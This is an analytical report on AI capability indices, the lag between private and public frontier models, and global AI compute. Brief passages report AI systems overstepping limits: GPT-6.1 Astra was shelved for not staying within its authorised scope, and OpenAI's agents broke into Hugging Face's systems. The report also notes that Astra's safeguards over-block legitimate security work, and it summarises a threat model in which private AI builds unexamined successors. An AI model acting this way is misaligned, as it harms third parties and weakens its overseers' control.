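Some tests also reject correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

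The audit also found contamination: models had seen some of the problems during training and could remember the answers. Contamination raises scores, whereas faulty tests mostly lower them, so a score near the top of such a benchmark might reflect memory instead of skill. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of flaws in any one of them, but it does not help when a developer tunes its models to do well on benchmarks in general. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively than others, which would make those models look closer to the leading models than they are.

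Developers can also publish only their best results. To limit this, Epoch AI runs tests of its own and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

### The surrounding software and the budget

A model takes most of these tests inside a harness, a program that presents the task, runs the model's commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. It scored 99.9% on the same day in a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory.

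The figure from the standard harness is better for comparing rival companies, because that harness treats every model alike. The higher figure may be more relevant for judging how much a model helps its own developer, whose staff will use the best software they have. Ho and colleagues note that the results they took from outside sources mostly came from different harnesses for different models, so some of this variation also affects the ECI.

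Using more computation per answer has a similar effect. OpenAI sells several of its models in an ordinary version and a "Pro" version that does this. In Epoch AI's dataset, the Pro version scores 1.8 points higher for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty intervals, but the Pro version is ahead in all three pairs. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

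The cost of a given result is also hard to determine. OpenAI claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model had replaced Fable. The two models also ran at different effort settings. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* compares two contradictory sets of cost measurements for an earlier pair of models and concludes that neither model is cheaper in general.

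### Old values change

In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes in January to about 294 minutes in the October data file. A 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so it matters much less than the treatment of cheating. But comparing an old figure for one model with a corrected figure for the next can still make progress seem to slow when it hasn't.

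ECI values also change because Epoch AI estimates them all together, so a new benchmark result for one model can slightly shift the scores of others. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is at 161 in Epoch AI's trend dataset and 162 in Lee's comparison. The simplest precaution is to take every value from the same edition and record its date.

### Which model is best?

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale, and Lee shows that the ranking depends on the field. Astra had a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164.

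The ranking can also change with the choice of index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses a different selection of tests. (The cyber model in the title is available only to approved security customers, so it is not part of the public frontier.)

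Such differences partly reflect what each company trains for. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those their formula predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but often worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The formula cannot represent this because it gives each model only one capability value.

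A small gap could also be due to luck. The intervals of recent top models extend about three points on either side, so Astra's two-point lead could be noise. The overlap between intervals isn't enough to tell, because some errors affect both models in the same way. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives direct comparison between models as one reason for the change of method. The new version lets Epoch AI calculate how likely it is that one model is really ahead of another.

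In a simulation of competing projects, the choice of score can determine which project starts ahead. If both the general score and the software score rise by 14 points a year, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 1.7 months on the general score, but Anthropic leads by 2.6 months on the software score. If the simulation uses capability mainly to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, the software score is the better choice, since much of that research is writing and running code.

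Two numbers, one for general capability and one for software, probably capture most of what a month-by-month simulation can use. Tracking more skills would avoid having to choose among them, but each one needs its own starting value, growth rate and effect on the rest of the model. Each score would also draw on fewer tests. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a score in a single field, compared with four for the general index. A model about cyberattacks would need a third number, because neither of the other two reliably predicts skill at security.

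### Do the measures predict real work?

Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and no model met the standard it expects from an employee. Hong reports that the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI. A model can therefore have a high ECI and still fall short in an ordinary research job.

OpenAI has published more detailed figures from inside the company, where some of the models in use may be more capable than those the public can buy. According to a summary in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

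Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 25% when writing code for running and serving models and 29% when building environments for training and testing them. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so better models may not account for all of the rise in success rates.

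These shares are enough for a rough calculation of time horizons on real work. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of the two length bands gives:

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

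The 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in about seven months, doubling roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. The agents became much better at long tasks but still failed a fair share of short ones. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to task lengths well below those that OpenAI reported.

Naam found similar horizons for 80% success, about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work and that the gap is growing.

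Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, while a specialist who knows the company's code might be up to ten times as fast. A ten-hour task in METR's tests could therefore be a one-hour task at OpenAI. The remaining factor of three or four probably comes from vague instructions, messy code and results that no program can check.

Naam's argument that the gap is growing is convincing for 80% success but much less so for 50%. The better choice for a modeller depends on how people work with the AI. If researchers start many attempts and keep the good ones, a 50% chance is often enough. If nobody checks the results, even 80% may be too low.

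METR's November tests included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons measured on automatically scored tasks therefore give little information about whether an AI can choose a good research question.

A more direct test is to measure how much faster people work with a better model. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 as their assistant. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models are 7.5 ECI points apart, or about six months of progress at the frontier. By the rule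 of five points per doubling, that difference should make the time horizon 2.8 times as long, so the gain in working speed on this task was noticeably smaller than the expected gain in horizon. This kind of task also suits the models, because timing the script is enough to check the result.

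## How far ahead are the systems that companies keep private?

A leading company's best internal model is usually better than the best one it sells. The gap is hard to estimate, partly because "internal lead" can mean how capable the best private model is, who may use it, or how much work the company gives it.

A company can give more people access to a model without making it more capable. Anthropic gave its staff a first version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Six weeks later it gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. By then Anthropic's staff already relied on the model. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic describes using it "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less supervision than it gave earlier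 models.

A company may also make little use of a very capable private model at first. In summer 2026, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use before staff at large could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company halted work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet its new security rules. At that point, Astra's capability would have been a poor guide to how much it was speeding up OpenAI's research.

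Customers do not always get a model's full capabilities, even after its public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026 with extra classifiers, programs that detect risky requests. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model or developing frontier AI, an older Opus model answers instead. A customer who wanted help with a large training pipeline therefore got the older model, while Anthropic's researchers had Mythos 5.

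### The dated cases

The release lag is the time between a model's first substantial internal use and its public release. Companies rarely say when that internal use began, so the table uses the earliest dated sign that a model was in use or being tested, often the day an outside evaluator received access. For every model except Mythos Preview, internal use probably began earlier, so the listed lag is a minimum.

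| Model | Earliest dated use or test | Restricted release | Public release | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | – | March 2023 | At least 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | – | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | – | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | – | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
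| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | 15 weeks to Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No date published | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | – | Shelved | Open |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | – | None by 6 October 2026 | Open |
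| Gemini 4 Argon | No date published | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | At least 13 days |

The dates for the first four models come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list its author compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. It covers only models for which someone disclosed the testers' access. The short lags of 2025 therefore show how late outside testers got access, and the companies' own staff may have had these models for much longer.

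OpenAI at first kept the full version of GPT-2 from the public in 2019 because nobody knew what fluent machine-written text might do. *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter article, calls that the only precedent for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's reason was more specific, since the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

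OpenAI disclosed Astra while it was still private, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. The company said that, after recent internal evaluations, it could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Members of its Daybreak security programme were the first customers to get the model, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

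Google's documented gap between limited and general release was shorter. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes a launch limited to vetted security partners, with no date for a public release. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access in *Gemini 4 Argon*, although free users of the Gemini app still had to wait. The Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) mentions "months of delays" before the launch, so Google's staff could have had some version of Argon for far longer than 13 days.

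### Turning months into a capability gap

If a company improves at a steady pace and releases each model after the same delay, the gap between its private and public systems is

gap = pace × release lag

If private systems are four months ahead of public ones and capability rises 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is 15 × 4/12, or 5 points. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 14 points a year, the gap is 4.7 points.

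Mythos Preview allows a rough check of the formula. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from mostly internal benchmarks. On that scale, Mythos 5 scores 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scores 158.9, a difference of 2.4 points. On Epoch AI's scale, Fable 5 is 7.5 points above Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in February. If a point means about the same on both scales, Mythos Preview was about 5 points ahead of Opus 4.6 (7.5 minus 2.4). The formula gives 4 points for the 105 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and Fable 5's release. The data are too uncertain for this close agreement to mean much, because Anthropic warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, and its 95% interval for Mythos 5 alone is eight points wide.

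The formula gives an average. In practice the gap shrinks on the day of a release and then grows until the next one. A bigger problem is that the pace in the formula has to be the pace inside the company, while outsiders can only see the pace of public releases. Suppose the lag is always four months and progress inside the company doubles from 15 to 30 points a year at month 0:

| Months after the speed-up | Best private model | Best public model | Gap |
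| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | +5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | +15 | +5 | 10 |

For the first four months, public models improve at the old rate, because the company built them before the speed-up. An outsider using the public trend at month 4 would estimate a gap of 5 points when the true gap was 10. After that, the public score rises 1.25 points a month faster than the old trend. Because each score is uncertain by about three points, the change would take more than two further months to stand out. The company could therefore be improving its models at double speed for over half a year before outsiders could be reasonably sure.

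Anthropic has looked for such an acceleration in its own data. Mythos Preview was above the company's earlier trend, and Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount. Anthropic reads this as a one-off jump followed by progress at the old rate. Compounding gains would have put Mythos 5 further above the trend. This is decent evidence against a doubling before June 2026, though it depends on only one model after Mythos Preview.

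### The models that never came out

The time a company keeps a model private is known only once it releases the model. An average over released models leaves out those that have been waiting longest, so it underestimates the lag.

Suppose that staff at several companies started using six models internally. Four were released 1, 2, 4 and 5 months later, and the other two are still private after 3 and 9 months. The average lag of the released models is 3 months, but this leaves out the model that has already been private for 9 months.

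Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each patient for as long as the researchers observed them. Applied to the six models, it asks at each release what share of the models still under observation came out at that point:

| Months since first use | Models still private and under observation | Released | Estimated share still private afterwards |
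| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |

The model that has been private for three months counts in the first two rows and then drops out, because nobody knows yet whether it will be released in its fourth month. The share of models still private falls below half at month 4, so the median lag is 4 months, compared with 3 months for the released models alone.

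The average lag changes more. If a private model has the same chance of release every month, the best estimate of the average lag is the total time all the models spent in private divided by the number of releases. The six models spent a total of 24 months in private, and four were released, which gives 6 months, compared with 3 months before the correction. At 14 index points a year, the estimated gap rises from 3.5 points to 7.

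This correction assumes that the unreleased models will eventually come out much as the others did, but GPT-6.1 Astra may never be released. Some internal systems were never meant for sale. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes one example, a coding assistant trained on Google's proprietary data. For a simulation, it is usually better to measure how long the public waits for any model of equal capability. By that definition, the lag for Mythos Preview ended after three and a half months, when Fable 5 was released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the meantime, but both were less capable than Mythos Preview, so anyone who followed only those two releases would have missed the lag.

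No statistical method can count models that nobody outside the company has heard of, but the known cases may over-represent long delays and dangerous models, because these attract attention. With so few dates, choosing a starting value is mostly a matter of judgement. A lag of two to five months for a leading project fits the better-documented cases and equals 2.3 to 5.8 index points. Adding this to the estimate of 169 to 170 for the public frontier on 1 December 2026 puts the best private model at roughly 172 to 175. A modeller should allow some chance of a much larger gap, particularly at a company that has recently shelved a release.

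### How good is the evidence?

System cards, the technical reports that developers publish with their models, offer the most reliable dates for first internal use, but each company chooses what to include. Anthropic gave the exact day for Mythos Preview. Two months later, its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentioned extensive use before release without saying when this began. OpenAI's card for Astra has a section on internal deployment that gives no starting date. System cards also normally appear on release day, when the model is no longer private. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

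Outside evaluators often have too little time to learn what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

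Warnings and incident reports sometimes reveal a model while it is still private, as OpenAI's August announcement did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI informed the administration voluntarily. Such disclosures mostly concern dangerous skills, so a company would have no similar reason to disclose a private model that was exceptionally good at choosing research questions but no better than its predecessor at hacking.

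Companies also reveal private models by publicizing the models' results. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts through OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each manuscript took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the results, but not all, have computer-checked proofs.

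The manuscripts OpenAI published are strong evidence that it had a private model with remarkable mathematical ability, even if some of the proofs turn out to be wrong. They are much weaker evidence of the model's general capability, because OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish and a few thousand mathematics problems cannot place a model on an index that also covers programming and other work. OpenAI also did not name the model, so outsiders may not recognise it when it goes on sale and might not learn how long it was kept private. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya expected OpenAI to wait months before releasing an earlier model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

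Remarks by staff can be hard to turn into dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of that model, in June and October 2024, and he did not specify which one he meant, so the time from training to release could have been two to nine months. Staff opinions about capability are also uncertain. Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the employees.

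Leaks are sometimes the only source of information about a cancelled model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. They can show that the model exists, but they rarely show when the company began using it internally or how it scores on tests that outsiders could repeat.

Internal use is harder to estimate than capability. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, Google claims that Argon raised the number of code changes submitted by its AI agents by more than 35%. Anthropic drew examples of Mythos 5's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses, and OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. None of these figures measures the share of a company's research that uses its private models. Anthropic has published some records that would help, but withholds others for competitive reasons.

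### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before releasing a new model, such a developer must publish a report on its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay about the gap between internal and public systems, notes that New York's RAISE Act imposes the same requirements from the start of 2027. Both laws require this report only when a model is deployed publicly, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps internal.

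California's separate rule on internal use requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services the confidential quarterly summaries mentioned earlier. These summaries deal with catastrophic risk, so even an official who reads them may not learn how much of the company's research the model does. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to publish a model's training compute, so an outsider learns at most that it exceeded the threshold.

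The European Union's threshold is a tenth of California's. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by default as posing systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be above this threshold but well below California's. Developers must also record training compute in technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request, but they don't have to publish the figure.

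Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also send the AI Office a safety report on each of these models. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, which is closer than the California report to the information needed for a scenario model. The public may see a summary at most. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, far more than outside testers had with recent Claude models.

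It is less clear whether these laws cover a model that a company never intends to sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Courts and regulators would still have to adopt that reading. For now, regulators may learn enough to narrow the estimates in this section, but everyone else has to rely on what companies publish when they release a model.

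### Access in different countries

The public frontier could also differ between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compared 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

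Very few of these cases affected the best model at the time. The UK never waited for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but European developers could use the model through its API from the start. GovAI found no delays for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Most simulations therefore need only one public frontier.

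The public frontier can go down as well as up. When the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026, the company withdrew both Fable, which was on general sale, and Mythos, which had a restricted release. A simulation that treats every release as permanent cannot represent such a drop.

### Does delay widen the gap?

The case for delay is clearest in cybersecurity. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, giving it to defenders first lets them fix some of those flaws before attackers can use it. Delaney and Acharya call this period an "adaptation buffer". The developer can also use the time to strengthen its own protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would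 also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such delays may do more harm than good. Its main concern is that a company could use a private AI to automate AI research and build a far more powerful successor whose goals no outsider has had a chance to examine. Delaying public release wouldn't prevent this, because it would happen inside the company. Delay also leaves governments and the public with an outdated picture of what AI can do, and concentrates the best systems in fewer hands. The essay tentatively recommends that a company delay a release only if it also slows development and internal use.

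The essay acknowledges that a delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, especially for biological weapons, where defence is harder than in cybersecurity. Public release also gives rival developers a better research assistant and lets them train their own models on its answers, which the author considers perhaps the biggest drawback. Anthropic's classifiers for frontier AI development are an attempt to limit this. But not wanting to help rivals is also a selfish reason for companies to keep a good model private, as Delaney and Acharya point out, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is for safety or advantage.

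The disagreement depends largely on what the company does while the public waits. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview for its own work, so the essay's argument applies in full to Anthropic, although even its partners had no access for the first 42 days of the wait. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development as well as its release. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did not restart a larger training run for future versions until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked that caution to the risks of developing and testing models internally, which are the essay's concern.

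A scenario model needs separate settings for delaying a release and for slowing internal work. If a company delays a release by two months but continues internal work at its usual pace, the gap between its private and public systems grows by about 2.3 index points. If it stops internal progress for the same two months, the gap doesn't change, but any rival that keeps working gains two months on it.

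## How much AI computing power exists in the world, and who owns it?

A company's computing power partly determines how quickly it can improve its private systems, and all frontier projects draw on the same world stock of AI chips. If a simulation doesn't limit their total use to that stock, the projects could keep growing at their recent rates until together they used more chips than existed.

Epoch AI estimates chip sales for each maker and adds them up. It believes the result is the most complete public total.

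### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI attributes more than 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia. It estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's revenue by its prices. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing products. Software and cloud services brought in perhaps 3% of that, leaving about $99 billion from hardware. About 13% of this came from the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules for China, and another $11 billion came from the first chips of the new Blackwell generation. The remaining $75 billion came from the H100 and an updated version, the H200. At Epoch AI's average price of $28,200 for 2024, that is about 2.7 million chips.

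Reported prices for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a bare chip and others for a share of a complete server. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which are 8% too high and 15% too low, but errors of this size matter little to most simulations.

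Estimating the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more steps because Google mostly uses them itself or rents them out. Google buys them from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Broadcom said that roughly 65% of its AI chip revenue came from custom processors, which comes to about $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of making it and Broadcom's profit margin. For example, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin.

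The result also depends on which TPUs Google bought. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the older v5e chips (74,000 H100e) or about 244,000 of the newer v6e chips (226,000 H100e). In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimates, mainly by assuming that Google switched to new generations faster. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised their estimated computing power by 36%.

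The total leaves out some chips, such as those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and those from start-ups. Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world's stock. The total also includes chips that owners have retired, but sales have grown so fast that old chips are only a small part of it.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e because they perform about the same number of operations per second. The difference in memory matters most for inference, when a chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training, because calculation speed usually limits a training run.

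The H20 is a more extreme case. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, but Chinese customers paid about $12,000 for one, over 40% of the price of an H100. They had few alternatives, so the price is an imperfect measure of the chip's value, but it suggests the H20 was more useful to them than its rated speed implies.

The conversion can also depend on the number format. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, counts as 0.26 H100e based on its reported 8-bit speed and about 0.35 based on its reported 16-bit speed. Some older chips don't support 8-bit calculation, so Epoch AI compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. Because the H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, these chips count for half as much as they would in a 16-bit comparison.

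The unit also doesn't measure networking. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so 100,000 H100e in one well-connected data centre can do work that the same number spread across small sites can't.

These omissions can affect growth rates as well as levels. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's inference index, which counts memory and networking. A simulation that sets the number of AI research assistants in proportion to H100e may therefore underestimate a year's growth in their number by a factor of nearly 1.8.

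### The world total

Epoch AI's first estimate of global AI computing power, published on 8 January 2026, was more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By May, the estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

In July 2026 the New York Times, quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly*, reported about 20 million AI chips in data centres. This is not an update to the similar figure from earlier in the year, because it is a count of chips of all kinds, and many of the newer ones count as more than one H100e each.

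A modeller can update the total by projecting the growth in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. If sales kept growing at that rate, makers had sold about 46 million H100e in total by 1 December 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs provide a partial check. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of the 8 million that this calculation gives for all makers. That share is plausible because Google owned about a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

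The total depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's average for the whole stock since 2022, it would be about 60 million. The lower rate is the better choice because that average includes the exceptional growth of 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not contributed to the company's reported sales by July.

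### Sold chips and working chips

A chip can't be used until it is installed in a server, connected and supplied with power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this took about three months from delivery. By late 2025 it took weeks. Epoch AI's figures sometimes include chips before the final customer has received them, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a company that assembles servers.

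Nobody publishes the industry-wide lag between a chip's sale and its installation, so Epoch AI calculated how many chips were working at the end of 2025 under two assumptions. With a one-quarter lag, the working chips are those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter lag, they are those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. The same calculation for 1 December 2026 starts from 46 million H100e sold and gives about 37 million working with a one-quarter lag and 29 million with a two-quarter lag.

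The lag also affects estimates of each company's share. OpenAI reports the power capacity of data centres it already uses, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e for the end of 2025. That is 8.5% of all chips sold by then, but 14% of the working stock if the lag was two quarters. Because OpenAI's figure covers only working chips, the working stock is the right total to compare it with.

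### Counting chips from above

Data centres provide separate evidence. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track large sites and estimate their power capacity. Dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment, gives an estimate of the number of chips. In an example from Epoch AI, an H100 needs 1,500 watts, so 150 megawatts of computing equipment would support 100,000 H100s. The estimate can change by up to 30% depending on whether the power figure also includes cooling and other overheads.

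Epoch AI estimated the world total of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from the number at two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi. It estimated that these sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had just over a million of the chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing by both shares gives a world total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

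Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million chips. This was near the bottom of the interval and well below the 2.5 million that Epoch AI had first published using this kind of evidence. The count at the two sites was consistent with Amazon's figure, so most of the error probably came from Epoch AI's assumptions about chips it couldn't see. The correction lowered the world total by about 0.7 million H100e, or roughly 4%.

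Satellite images work best for very large sites, which are growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100e. But the sites Epoch AI tracks contain only a minority of the world's AI chips. Images also can't show who is using a building. For example, Colossus 1 in Memphis belongs to SpaceX's AI division, but Anthropic rents it.

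### Who owns the chips?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The table gives approximate holdings at that date, including chips that were not yet working.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% |
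| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.1 | just over 5% |
| All others | 4.6 | 23% |

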